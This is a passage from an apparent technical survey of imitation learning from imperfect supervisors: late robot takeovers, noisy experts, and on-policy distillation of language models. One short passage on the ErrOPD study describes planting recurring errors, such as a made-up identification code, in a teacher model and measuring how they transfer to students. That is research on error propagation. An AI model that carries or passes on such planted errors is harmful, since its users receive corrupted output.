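In one simulation, arrow keys changed an object's velocity, but the user believed that each key set the velocity directly. The object therefore kept drifting after each press and often circled the target or left the screen. The method correctly inferred that the user was ignoring inertia, and with its help the object usually went straight to the target. In another simulation, the user had mixed up the buttons for moving around a grid. The user's beliefs were much easier to infer when the mix-up was the same everywhere than when it varied across the grid.

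Ignoring such beliefs can also lead to the wrong conclusion about what somebody wants. A standard goal-inference method learned the wrong rewards from the user with mixed-up buttons, but learned accurate ones once the researchers supplied the inferred beliefs.

They then tested the method on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. They used the method to compare 100 versions of the game's physics and found that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. With help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Players also switched between controls more often with help, making 84 actions a minute instead of 18.

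Players' ratings suggest the system carried out what they meant to do. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "my actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, an increase that could be due to chance.

The experiment does not show why people played as they did. A player who understands the physics but reacts late may look much like one who thinks the game is slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues also note that people may know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The spacecraft moved 30% more slowly on average with help, which could make the game easier for anyone. The study had no condition in which the game was simply slower.

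The method requires a model of the machine's true dynamics. In the continuous tasks, it inferred at most seven numbers describing the user's beliefs. It also assumes those beliefs stay the same. If a player learns the real physics while the system is still correcting for the old mistake, the correction will send the spacecraft the wrong way, so engineers would have to keep updating their estimate of the player's beliefs.

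## What does the learner miss when a supervisor steps in late?

A person supervising a robot can also take control late. If the robot has been going wrong for many seconds before the person reacts, the training data begin at the end of the mistake.

In HG-DAgger, the takeover method of Kelly and colleagues, the policy drives on its own after an initial round of cloning. When the supervisor thinks the situation has become unsafe, they take over and steer back to safety. Only the supervisor's actions during these takeovers are added to the training data. In a test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the resulting policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. These counts are too small to show whether HG-DAgger is better than DAgger.

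Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and its policy steers 3° to the right of the road, towards a tree 3 m to the side. The car drifts sideways by about half a metre a second. A supervisor who reacts after one second demonstrates a gentle correction from half a metre off course. One who reacts after five seconds demonstrates a hard swerve from 2.6 m off course, just before the tree. The swerve also takes the car back through the half-metre point, but heading towards its lane, so the data contain no example of what to do at that point when the car is heading away from its lane. A policy trained on late takeovers may therefore drift, swerve at the last moment, and drift again.

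Kelly and colleagues warn that their method does not suit tasks in which people cannot quickly notice and react to danger. Late takeovers would also affect their measure of risk. They trained several networks as one policy and recorded how much the networks disagreed whenever the human took over. They then set a danger threshold at the average disagreement in the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, runs that started above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs that started below it. If the supervisor always waits until the car is about to crash, the recorded disagreement will probably be higher, and the resulting threshold will classify too many dangerous situations as safe.

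### Passing the blame back in time

A similar problem arises when people train machines with ratings instead of takeovers. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches an agent and rates its behaviour as good or bad while it acts. The agent learns to predict the ratings and chooses actions with high predicted ratings. Because each rating arrives a little late, TAMER spreads it over recent actions according to how likely the person was to be reacting to each one. For example, if the agent acts every 0.2 seconds and people take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to respond, with every delay in that range equally likely, three past actions each receive a third of the rating. Over many ratings, the action that caused the bad ratings accumulates more of them than the actions around it.

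COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats a rating as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. A trainer may praise an action when a beginner takes it but criticise the same action from an agent that usually does better. COACH shifts each rating back in time by a fixed delay, then spreads it over earlier actions, with less for older ones. If the share falls by 10% a step, an action ten steps before the latest action credited gets about 35% as much.

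In 2020, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, applied a similar idea to takeovers. They reasoned that a supervisor who leaves the robot alone is approving of what it does, and that a takeover is a complaint about what it has just done. Their method gives every action in every state a cost, Q, and has the policy choose the cheapest action. The recordings set three requirements:

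- Q should be below a fixed limit for the robot's actions long before a takeover.
- Q should be above the limit for the robot's last few actions before a takeover.
- During a takeover, the human's action should have a lower Q than any alternative.

Training penalises each violation of a requirement in proportion to its size. HG-DAgger uses only the last requirement, that the policy copy the supervisor's recoveries. Spencer and colleagues proved that a policy trained this way can learn to copy recoveries almost perfectly while remaining arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them.

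In a test on a one-tenth-scale model car, HG-DAgger and the new method both learned to take a right-hand corner without collisions, while a cloned policy still had not after 1,680 human-labelled samples. HG-DAgger needed fewer human samples than the new method (223 against 311), but its final policy weaved through the corner. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the human driver. Most of HG-DAgger's training data came from sharp recoveries, so the policy had few examples of smooth driving.

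The new method marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The car's planner looked 15 steps ahead, about 3 m, and this was usually much longer than the supervisor's reaction time. A fixed window stops working when the delay is long or varies a lot. Suppose a robot makes one bad move, and the supervisor takes over either 10 or 40 steps later:

| Takeover comes after | Window of 15 steps | Window of 40 steps |
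|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | Marks the bad move, and 5 harmless steps before it, as bad | Marks the bad move, and 30 harmless steps before it, as bad |
| 40 steps | Marks the bad move, and the 24 steps after it, as good | Marks everything from the bad move onwards as bad |

If the learner labels only a short window before each takeover as bad, it will treat the original mistake as good driving when the supervisor is late. Lengthening the window means that some good driving gets labelled as bad when the supervisor is prompt. TAMER and COACH were built to handle reaction times, which vary within a fairly narrow range, but the delay before a takeover may also include time the supervisor spent looking elsewhere or waiting to see whether the robot would recover.

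### Asking the supervisor how late they were

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, deal with varying delays by asking the supervisor about them. They assume that the supervisor has a private sense of how bad each action is, adds this up over a window of recent steps, and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance α:

c*(s₁, a₁) + c*(s₂, a₂) + … + c*(s_w, a_w) > α.

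Here c* is the private cost of an action and w is the window length, for example 30 steps. An attentive supervisor has a low α and reacts to small errors, while a distracted or trusting one has a high α and lets errors build up. A single very bad action can exceed the limit immediately.

People are poor at giving exact numbers, so the supervisor chooses one of four levels after each takeover, or after all the data have been collected:

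1. The robot made a minor mistake, such as slowing slightly.
2. It made a serious mistake, such as one that would have led to a crash within ten steps.
3. It was about to fail unless somebody acted immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or the supervisor took over too late to prevent a crash.

These levels make it possible to compare stretches of driving. Suppose one stretch ended in a takeover when the supervisor's tolerance was at level 2, so its total cost was above 2. Another had no takeover with the tolerance at level 1, so its total cost was below 1, and the first stretch must have been worse. If the tolerance during the second stretch had been at level 3, the two couldn't be compared, because the supervisor might have tolerated a higher cost than that of the first stretch.

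A network then learns a cost c for every action from these comparisons. If C₁ and C₂ are the total costs it gives to two stretches, the model's probability that the first was worse is

exp(C₁) / [exp(C₁) + exp(C₂)].

Training adjusts the costs to make the known answers probable, which is how the method can find the bad actions inside a long window. The probability depends only on C₁ − C₂, so any cost the two stretches share cancels out. Suppose both stretches begin with 28 steps of ordinary driving, then the first has two steps of drifting and the second has two more of ordinary driving. If drifting and ordinary driving have the same cost, the probability is 50%. To increase it, training has to raise the cost of drifting relative to ordinary driving. When the gap reaches 1 per step, the probability is 88%.

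Comparisons alone leave the costs partly undetermined, since adding the same amount to every step changes nothing. Zhu and colleagues therefore also add random noise to the supervisor's recorded actions and train the network to predict the size of the noise. An unaltered human action then costs about 0, and an action that differs from it by 0.5 costs about 0.5. The full loss for the cost network is

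β × (comparison loss) + (predicted cost − size of noise)² + a penalty on large weights,

where β sets the importance of the comparisons. Finally, a new policy π trains on

c(s, π(s))² + |π(s) − a*|² + a penalty on large weights.

The second term is ordinary cloning of the human action a*, and it applies only where a human was in control. The first term applies to every recorded state, so the policy also gets guidance for the seconds when the car was drifting and nobody had yet corrected it. That guidance can still be wrong, because the robot may never have tried the right action in those states, and the network must then estimate that action's cost from other situations.

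*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) also uses takeovers as warnings. A foot pedal records when the human controls a robot hand, and a model trained on these records steers the policy away from risky actions.

### How much does lateness cost?

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay on HG-DAgger with a simulated humanoid. People could not control its many joints, so a trained policy acted as the supervisor and took over when the learner's actions had differed from its own by too much. The datasets were the same size and differed only in how late the takeovers came:

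| Delay in the training data | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Low | 4165 |
| Average | 3714 |
| High | 3343 |

High delay reduced the reward by about a fifth. With 150 high-delay takeovers, the new method reached a reward of 3863, recovering 63% of that loss. However, the results varied by about 310 in either direction, and a method using ordinary comparisons between stretches of behaviour reached 3739. The simulated supervisor also followed the accumulated-error rule that the new method assumes, and real people may not.

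Human supervisors took part in three simulated driving tasks. The researchers asked them to become more tolerant as the policy improved, so some of the delay was deliberate, but the supervisors also missed errors or waited to see if the car would recover. The clearest difference came on a busy four-lane highway, where a run ended early if the car crashed or left the road:

| Training method | Distance travelled (simulator units) | Runs that ended early |
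|---|---|---|
| Delay labels and learned costs | 928 | 34% |
| The same, with inaccurate delay labels | 706 | 58% |
| Comparisons chosen by the supervisor | 513 | 83% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| Costs learned only from noise added to human actions | 381 | 84% |
| The method of Spencer and colleagues | 130 | 100% |

The inaccurate labels were the tolerances the researchers had asked for, rather than the ones the supervisors reported after each takeover. Using them more than halved the method's advantage over HG-DAgger, so the answers need to be fairly accurate even though there are only four of them.

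The policy trained with Spencer and colleagues' method drove fastest but never finished a run. Zhu and colleagues explain that it learned to treat as acceptable whatever the robot was doing when nobody intervened, including the early part of many crashes.

The highway test favoured the new method in two ways. The method had over 2,200 takeovers to learn from, the most of any task, and it also used extra runs without a supervisor, in which every crash automatically counted as level 4. Without those extra runs, it still did much better than HG-DAgger, travelling 833 units and ending early half the time. The method also needed its noise term, since 99% of runs ended early without it.

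In a roundabout task, the new method completed 72% of runs, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger. At an intersection, it did not improve the completion rate (51% compared with 52%), though slightly fewer runs ended early (40% compared with 45%). Other simulated cars often crashed and blocked the intersection, which limited how many runs any policy could complete.

### What makes people step in?

Both the fixed window and the accumulated-error rule are guesses about human behaviour. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, propose another. In their model, a person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and takes over if their own action seems better by more than the effort of intervening. The probability of a takeover is

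Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − effort),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 50% at zero. If the effort is 2 and the person's own action is better by 1, they step in 16% of the time. If it is better by 3, they do so 84% of the time. This offers one explanation for late takeovers: a supervisor who trusts the robot expects it to correct itself, so intervening hardly seems worth the effort. The method learns the supervisor's expectations together with the policy, but its formula looks only at the present moment.

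Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that the robot's recent progress matters more than its current action to when a supervisor takes over. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks each, which gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a good policy for each task and used it to estimate how close the arm was to success at every step. The quality of the robot's current action was almost the same at takeovers as at other times. Takeovers differed in that the robot had made little progress, or had gone backwards, over the preceding steps.

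A supervisor who waits for progress to stall always steps in somewhat late, because the mistake that caused the stall came earlier. According to the study, participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they had been told to do this, the instructions may explain part of the pattern.

Individual takeovers were still hard to predict. A rule based on stalled progress identified 61% of takeovers, but only 18% of the moments it flagged were takeovers. A rule based on the quality of the current action did worse, identifying 45% of takeovers, with 11% of its flags correct. Random guesses made at the overall takeover rate were correct 8% of the time.

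In experiments, the progress rule was a better substitute for human supervisors than the other simulated rules. Six learning methods, ranked by final success rate, came out in the same order with simulated supervisors that followed the progress rule as with four human supervisors. The order was different when the simulated supervisors reacted to bad actions or intervened at random.

The study also found that people's corrections were often poor. After a human's action during a takeover, the robot needed on average 3.2 times as many steps to finish as after the best available action, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the human left the robot further from its goal than before. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. HG-DAgger copies all of these actions, and Zhu and colleagues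 give every step under human control a cost of zero.

### Rewarding a correction without rewarding the failure

Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that a robot should treat a correction as a suggestion worth trying. Their method, Q-OIL, is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the robot for completing the task and adds a small bonus for each action the human took during a takeover. The bonus encourages the robot to act as the human did, but the robot can still learn something better from the task reward.

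Giving the bonus in the simplest way would teach the robot to get stuck, because getting stuck brings a takeover. In reinforcement learning, an action's value is normally its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, discounted by a factor γ, so a bonus also raises the value of the actions that led to it. If γ is 0.9 and a takeover lasts ten steps, each with a bonus of 0.1, the start of the takeover is worth 0.65 and the mistake just before it is worth 0.59. An action that leads to success without help, with a reward of 1 arriving 20 steps later, is worth only 0.12.

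Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates:

task value = task reward + γ × *task value* of what follows

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + γ × *task value* of what follows

The policy chooses actions by their optimistic value. Since both estimates use the task value for everything that comes later, a bonus on one action does not affect the value of earlier actions. In the example, each human action gains 0.1 and the mistake before the takeover gains nothing. As the robot improves, takeovers become rarer, and fewer of the steps it learns from have a bonus. The policy also copies the human actions directly, but with a low weight.

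When the researchers used a single estimate instead, success fell as they increased the bonus. In a small navigation task on a grid, the bonus spread to every square the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck before reaching the goal.

Q-OIL did better in two tasks than a method that combines reinforcement learning and copying but gives no bonus. With Q-OIL, a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the other method never completed the task. In pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and the other method in 3 of 10. Q-OIL also needed less human control during training, at 18% of steps against 25% for the backpack task and 11% against 24% for the pouring task.

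In simulations, HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL when the supervisor was perfect, but Q-OIL outperformed it as the corrections got worse. Q-OIL also does not penalize the actions that led to a takeover, so the robot has to learn from the task reward that they fail, which could take a long time if success is rare.

### Learning from what the robot did alone

Supervisors usually control a robot only a small part of the time, so most of a recording shows the robot acting by itself. HG-DAgger discards this part. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, argued that discarding it can cause the policy to change too much between rounds and make new mistakes. They keep the robot's actions as examples but draw half of every training batch from takeovers. If takeovers make up 10% of the data, each human action then counts nine times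 as much as each robot action. They assume that people take over at bottlenecks, such as inserting a pod into a coffee machine, where only a precise sequence of movements works.

If the supervisor steps in late, the actions the new policy copies include the robot's mistakes before the takeover. In *Old Experience, New Lessons*, Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) tested three ways of copying the robot's old actions, including the method of Mandlekar and colleagues, on five simulated tasks. Most results were worse than those of a policy trained only on human corrections, even when the copied actions came only from successful runs.

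They suggest replacing the old actions with better ones. A later version of the policy has learned from more corrections, so it may know what the robot should have done in an earlier situation. Their method works as follows:

1. Later versions of the policy each propose an action for every recorded situation that lacks a human label.
2. The method accepts the latest proposal only if at least ten versions are available and they largely agree.
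3. It draws a region around the accepted action, with a radius equal to the distance between that action and the robot's original one.
4. The next policy learns to choose an action somewhere inside this region.

The region matters because several versions can agree on the same wrong answer. In one assembly task, the full method succeeded 99% of the time. The success rate fell to 36% when the policy had to match the proposed actions almost exactly, and to 9.5% when the method accepted every proposal without checking for agreement.

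On a real tomato-picking robot, the method succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 40% for a policy trained only on complete sequences of human corrections. Part of this gain came from using shorter fragments of human control, which raised success to 60% without relabelling.

The simulated supervisor in these experiments always acted perfectly and stepped in as soon as the robot's action differed enough from its own, so the simulations provide little evidence about late takeovers. Relabelling also depends on what the corrections contain. If every takeover happens just in front of the tree, later versions of the policy may be no better than the first at correcting a small drift, though their outputs may still agree.

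### What a takeover means to each method

The methods differ in what they infer from the moment a human takes control, and so in what goes wrong when that moment comes late:

| Method | Meaning of a takeover | If it comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | The human's actions are right here | Nothing corrects the early mistakes |
| Spencer and colleagues | The last few robot actions were bad, and earlier ones were good enough | Early mistakes count as good |
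| Zhu and colleagues | Recent errors added up to more than the supervisor would tolerate | The method can blame early mistakes if they fall inside the window and the delay label is accurate |
| Mandlekar and colleagues | The robot has reached a difficult part of the task | The policy copies the early mistakes, with a low weight |
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | The human expects to do better by more than the effort of intervening | The wait counts as approval, unless the model puts it down to misplaced trust |
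| Teegavarapu and colleagues | The human's action is worth trying | Early mistakes earn no bonus, and only the task reward can discourage them |

Delay labels look most useful when the supervisor is skilled but inattentive and the robot has no automatic measure of success. Q-OIL suits tasks where the robot has such a measure and the corrections are clumsy. Neither team tested the other's method, so it is unclear which works better when corrections are both late and clumsy.

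### Letting the robot ask for the takeover

Engineers can also try to prevent late takeovers by having the robot decide when to hand over control, as in *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026). Five times a second, the system compares the camera images and the policy's planned movement with recordings of successful runs. If the match is poor twice in a row, the system passes control to the operator. It keeps checking what the policy would do and returns control to the policy once its planned movements match the recordings again.

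In one test, the researchers moved a box by 5 cm so that the robot's grasp failed. The system called the operator within three seconds of the failed grasp in all ten runs, and it raised no false alarms in ten undisturbed runs. Across seven two-armed tasks, two rounds of training raised average success from 31% to 80%, compared with 69% when operators decided for themselves when to switch. The automatic system also used less of the operator's time, averaging 123 seconds per task compared with 180. Manual switching did slightly better on two of the seven tasks.

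Tang and Zhi attribute much of the gain to returning control to the robot sooner. Operators who switch manually may keep control after the robot has recovered, which fills the training data with situations the policy could already handle.

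## When does noise in the expert's actions average out?

Demonstrations and corrections can also contain random errors. For a single decision, these errors do little harm because the right action becomes clear as labels accumulate. Over a long sequence of decisions, each error also changes the situations that follow, so more data may not help.

### When the expert never slips

Foster and colleagues proved a limit for cloning with log loss, R ln|Π| / n, that does not contain the horizon. To see why in a simplified case, suppose engineers have a list of a million candidate policies that includes the expert's, and every policy on the list always takes the same action in the same state. The log loss of a whole run is the sum of −ln p over its steps, which equals −ln of the probability that the candidate would have taken every recorded action. A candidate that would have acted differently from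 the expert at even one step gives the run a probability of zero, so it drops off the list.

Each recorded run therefore tests the whole policy once. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction q of runs passes n tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. After 1,000 runs, the chance that any candidate with q above 1.7% is still on the list is below 5%. So with at least 95% probability, the learner makes a mistake in at most 1.7% of runs and loses at most R in each of them, however long the runs are. The older bound of T²ε grows with the horizon because it starts from an error rate per step.

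However, the expert's policy has to be on the list. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* argues that this is a strong assumption for language models, because engineers would need a small enough set of candidates that still includes an exact model of how particular demonstrators behave. The horizon can also matter through the other terms. If every step can earn a point, R grows in proportion to the horizon. If the learner also has separate parameters for every step, instead of one policy throughout, ln|Π| grows in proportion too, and the quadratic dependence on the horizon returns.

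An expert who acts partly at random is harder to copy, because one disagreement with the expert no longer rules out a candidate policy. The limit becomes roughly R√(ln|Π| / n), so halving it takes four times as many runs instead of twice as many.

Under the same conditions, asking the expert about the learner's own runs, as DAgger does, brings no improvement in general over learning from recordings. A situation that arises in one run in a hundred has to arise before the learner can find out what to do in it, and that takes as many runs with questions as with recordings. DAgger's success in the kart race does not contradict this, because the learner there was a simple linear controller, which probably could not represent the human's steering.

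### Slips that enter the recording

Sriraman and colleagues studied a learner that should match a clean expert but can observe only a noisy one. The clean expert stands for the intended behaviour and the noisy one for the expert signal. In state s, the noisy expert takes action a with probability

(1 − η) π*(a|s) + η ν(a|s),

where π* is the clean expert's policy, η is the noise level, and ν is the distribution from which the slips come.

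During a demonstration, the expert carries out its slips, so each one affects the states that the recorder stores afterwards. A run of H steps (the T of the earlier bounds) contains no slip with probability (1 − η)^H:

| Noise level | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 5 in 10²³ |
| 20% | 11% | 2 in 10 billion | Practically none |

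A demonstration that contains a slip can still be useful. For example, a driver who swerves by accident and then recovers shows the learner how to recover. Slips do the most damage in tasks where what follows them isn't worth learning from.

Suppose a run leads through 100 rooms with three buttons in each. The right button opens the next room, and the other two end the run. Two candidate experts press the same buttons in the first 99 rooms and different ones in the last. Without noise, a single recording shows which of them is the real expert. Now suppose the expert slips 5% of the time, and that a slip in any of the first 99 rooms ends the run. Only one recording in 160 reaches the last room, and the others contain no information about which candidate is the real expert. With 200 rooms, one recording in 27,000 reaches the last room, and with 1,000 rooms, about one in 2 × 10²² does.

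Sriraman and colleagues used a construction of this kind to prove that any method that learns only from recordings needs, in the worst case, a number of runs that grows exponentially with the horizon, even if it knows the noise exactly. At a noise level of 5%, the number of runs needed doubles with about every 14 steps added to the horizon. Cloning with a correction for the known noise is guaranteed to need no more than roughly this many runs, so no other method using only the recordings could do much better in such tasks.

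The problem becomes serious only when η is large compared with 1/H. If the expert makes a mistake in 0.1% of its actions, about 90% of 100-step runs contain no mistakes.

### Asking the noisy expert about the learner's own run

Now suppose the learner walks through the rooms itself and asks the noisy expert which button to press in each one. The expert still names the wrong button 5% of the time, but nobody presses it, so the run continues.

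The learner can work through the rooms in order. In each new room it collects answers on nine separate runs and then adopts the most common one, which is wrong about one time in 30,000. This takes at most 900 runs for 100 rooms and 9,000 for 1,000 rooms.

Sriraman and colleagues proved a result of this kind for tasks in general, using an algorithm called NAIL, short for "noise-robust aggregation for imitation learning". It assumes that engineers know both η and ν, and that the clean expert's policy is on a finite list of candidates. The algorithm works as follows:

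1. Every candidate starts with the same weight.
2. The learner performs one run. In each state, it draws its action from the weighted average of the candidates' policies, without any added noise.
3. The noisy expert labels every state in that run, but the learner does not carry out the labels.
4. For each candidate, the algorithm adds the known noise to the candidate's policy and calculates how probable the H labels would then be. It multiplies the candidate's weight by the Hth root of that probability and rescales all the weights to sum to 1.
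5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for n rounds. The final policy is the weighted average from a round chosen at random.

Knowing the noise matters in step 4. Suppose there are seven possible actions, and 20% of the time the expert picks one of the seven at random. A candidate that predicted the label gives it a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/7, or 83%, and one that predicted a different action gives it 3%. A wrong label therefore counts against the right candidate without eliminating it. Ordinary log loss would eliminate a deterministic candidate the first time its prediction differed from the label.

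After n rounds, the expected distance between the learner's runs and the clean expert's is at most about

H / (1 − η) × √(ln|Π| / n).

The distance is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two policies produce the same runs equally often and 1 when they never produce the same run. To keep this limit constant, the number of runs must grow with the square of the horizon, so doubling the horizon requires four times as many runs. Some growth is unavoidable in the worst case, since Sriraman and colleagues also found tasks in which any method that queries the noisy expert needs a number of runs proportional to the horizon, H.

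### When nobody knows the noise exactly

If an expert presses button A 80% of the time and button B 20% of the time, no amount of data can show whether the presses of B are slips or deliberate variety.

Sriraman and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that the clean expert always does the same thing in the same state. The learner then needs only two upper limits: α for how often the expert slips, and ρ for the probability that a slip lands on any particular action. The theorem requires

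α(1 + ρ) < 1.

This condition makes the right action the most common one in every state, because the right action has a probability of at least 1 − α and any wrong action has at most αρ. If all the slips can be the same wrong action, ρ is 1 and the expert must slip less than half the time. The earlier expert, who errs 60% of the time and spreads those errors evenly over six wrong actions, meets the condition because α(1 + ρ) = 0.6 × 7/6 = 0.7, which is less than 1.

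NAILGUN, the algorithm for this case, takes the action with the most weight behind it in each state instead of drawing one at random. It also scores candidates more simply, multiplying a candidate's weight by a fixed factor for each label it predicted.

Its guarantee does not depend on the horizon. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the candidates that voted for it hold much of the weight, and the expert's labels in that run tend to shift weight from them to the right candidate. This can happen only a limited number of times before the right candidate wins every vote. With a million candidates, α at 5% and ρ at 1, the proof limits the expected number of runs with a mistake to 49, regardless of how many runs there are or how long they last.

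Neither algorithm is practical for a neural network, which has far too many possible settings to store a weight for each. In their experiments, Sriraman and colleagues kept the central idea but trained the networks in the usual way.

### Noisy teachers for language models

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model gives its next-token probabilities at each point in it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the forward version, the teacher draws a token at each point and the student learns to predict it. In the reverse version, the student draws the token, and training makes that token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does.

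Students normally write these answers by sampling. Sriraman and colleagues compared this with greedy writing and with ordinary cloning of recorded answers.

The first task was to add 31 numbers between 0 and 6, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The model wrote the running total after every number, so one mistake could make all the later totals wrong. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first error all its remaining digits were random, so only 0.3% of the recorded answers were certain to be correct throughout. When the student made an error in its own text, the teacher's later labels also became random, even in the condition with no other noise.

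| Training method | No added noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Learned, and fastest | Failed |
| Forward distillation, sampled text | Near chance | Failed |
| Reverse distillation, sampled text | Learned | Failed |
| Forward distillation, greedy text | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Reverse distillation, greedy text | 100% correct | 100% correct |

The methods that failed under noise had still not learned the task after three million examples.

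Having the teacher label the student's own text was evidently not enough. As with the expert who is right 70% of the time, a student that samples repeats the teacher's errors, which greedy decoding avoids. Here the decoding method also determines which labels the student gets. With sampling, 99.7% of the student's answers go wrong before the end, while greedy decoding reaches the later totals, where the teacher's labels are still informative. A little randomness in the student's writing was harmless, but higher temperatures made the noisy teacher's labels less useful.

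Cloning worked better when the sums were shorter or the expert was less noisy. In some of these cases, a little noise even helped. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that with mild noise, the learner sees situations outside the expert's usual runs.

The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school-level word problems in mathematics. The student was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters and the teacher one with a billion. The researchers made the teacher noisy by raising its sampling temperature from 1 to 4:

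| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own accuracy | 59.9% | 0% |
| Student before training | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| After cloning | Well below every distillation method | 0% |
| After forward distillation, sampled text | About 40% | 0% |
| After reverse distillation, sampled text | Slightly below 40% | 0% |
| After forward distillation, greedy text | About 40% | Above 9.1% |
| After reverse distillation, greedy text | Slightly below 40% | Above 9.1% |

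A student can therefore improve under a teacher that never gets an answer right. A rough calculation suggests how. Suppose that at temperature 1 the teacher gives the right token a probability of 90% and spreads the rest evenly over 100,000 others. Raising the temperature to 4 replaces each probability with its fourth root and rescales the results to sum to 1. The right token's probability drops to 0.03%, so the teacher writes gibberish. But that token is still about 31 times as likely as any other, and a student that sees enough of the teacher's labels could in principle pick it out.

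These models are small, and the theory handles this kind of noise well. Few developers would use a teacher at temperature 4. Even at temperature 1, the teacher gets 40% of the problems wrong, so it is "clean" only by comparison. Distillation also beat cloning at temperature 1, which the theory for clean experts does not predict. This is probably because the student is too small to represent its teacher, which breaks the assumption behind the result for cloning.

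### If the goal is to match the teacher, flaws included

The advantage of asking the teacher questions depends on what the student should match. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies students that should match the teacher itself as closely as possible. If the teacher reveals its full probabilities at every step, recordings of the teacher can give as good a guarantee as runs by the student. The result assumes the student's runs are not too unlikely under the teacher.

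Recordings of the teacher can even be better when the teacher provides only the probability of the action taken, because they show which actions the teacher prefers. A student that chooses its own actions may keep trying ones the teacher rarely takes, and learn only that each is wrong.

Liu and colleagues also proved that common forms of on-policy distillation can settle on a bad policy, because they judge every candidate on states that past versions of the student reached. Suppose policy A enters a certain side street in 1% of runs. It differs from the teacher there, with a loss of 10, and matches the teacher everywhere else, so its average loss is 0.1. Policy B always enters the side street and has a loss of 2. If training starts with B, all the data come from the side street, where A looks five times worse than B, so training keeps B and continues to collect data only from the side street.

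They fix this by giving a state less weight when the candidate would reach it less often than the policy that collected the data. A's cost in the side street then falls to 1% of its earlier value, or 0.1, so A wins.

### Errors that do not scatter

The noisy-expert model doesn't cover consistent mistakes, which look exactly like the expert's policy. Suppose the expert in the 100 rooms always presses the wrong button in five particular rooms and never makes a mistake anywhere else. Its average error rate is still 5%, but a learner that asks it nine times in one of those rooms gets the same wrong answer every time. If the learner trusts those answers, every run ends in the first such room it reaches. The theorem for unknown noise excludes this expert because it requires the right action to be the most common one in every state. Engineers who knew about the five rooms could correct the labels,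 but they would then already have the information that the expert lacks.

*ErrOPD* (2026) tested whether on-policy distillation passes a teacher's recurring error on to its student. The researchers trained teachers to cut lists off after the seventh item. One teacher did this in 48% of its answers and another in 78%. After 28 steps of forward distillation, the students of both teachers made the error in 76% of answers. After 42 steps, the rate had fallen to 25% for the first teacher's student and 63% for the second's, although most of the second student's output was no longer in a readable format.

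A longer planted error transferred only in part. Another teacher sometimes replaced the seventh item's identification code with a fixed, made-up one. Its student learned to depart from the real codes at that point but not to write the teacher's code. In on-policy distillation, the student gets labels for the rest of the code only after it has written the beginning, so it had few chances to learn the whole sequence. With cloning from recordings, the student would have seen the complete code every time the teacher wrote it.

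Sriraman and colleagues' model also uses the same noise level in every state, whereas a real teacher may become less reliable after the student has made a mistake. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this with Qwen3 models by cutting off students' answers to mathematics problems at various points and letting the teacher finish them. When the student's answer was heading for a wrong result, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as the student's part got longer.

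A stronger teacher may not solve this. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) paired one small student with three teachers of different sizes and found that the larger teachers' signals more often favoured wrong answers or disfavoured right ones. The paper attributes this trend to the student's text differing more from what a larger teacher would write.

In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), training used only problems that the student could not yet solve, so most of the teacher's labels came after an error. The student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's, but it was no more accurate than before training. Copying reference solutions did not help either. The room example avoids this difficulty because a wrong button ends the run, while a language model that has made an error keeps writing and receiving labels.

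Discarding every answer that ends up wrong would waste good labels, since the early steps may be sound. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) points out that some of the teacher's labels on the student's text can be useful even when the teacher itself fails the problem. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* trains on the whole answer when the student succeeds and only on the opening part when it fails. This requires a way to check the final answer that does not depend on the teacher.

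## What happens when the expert knows or can do more than the learner?

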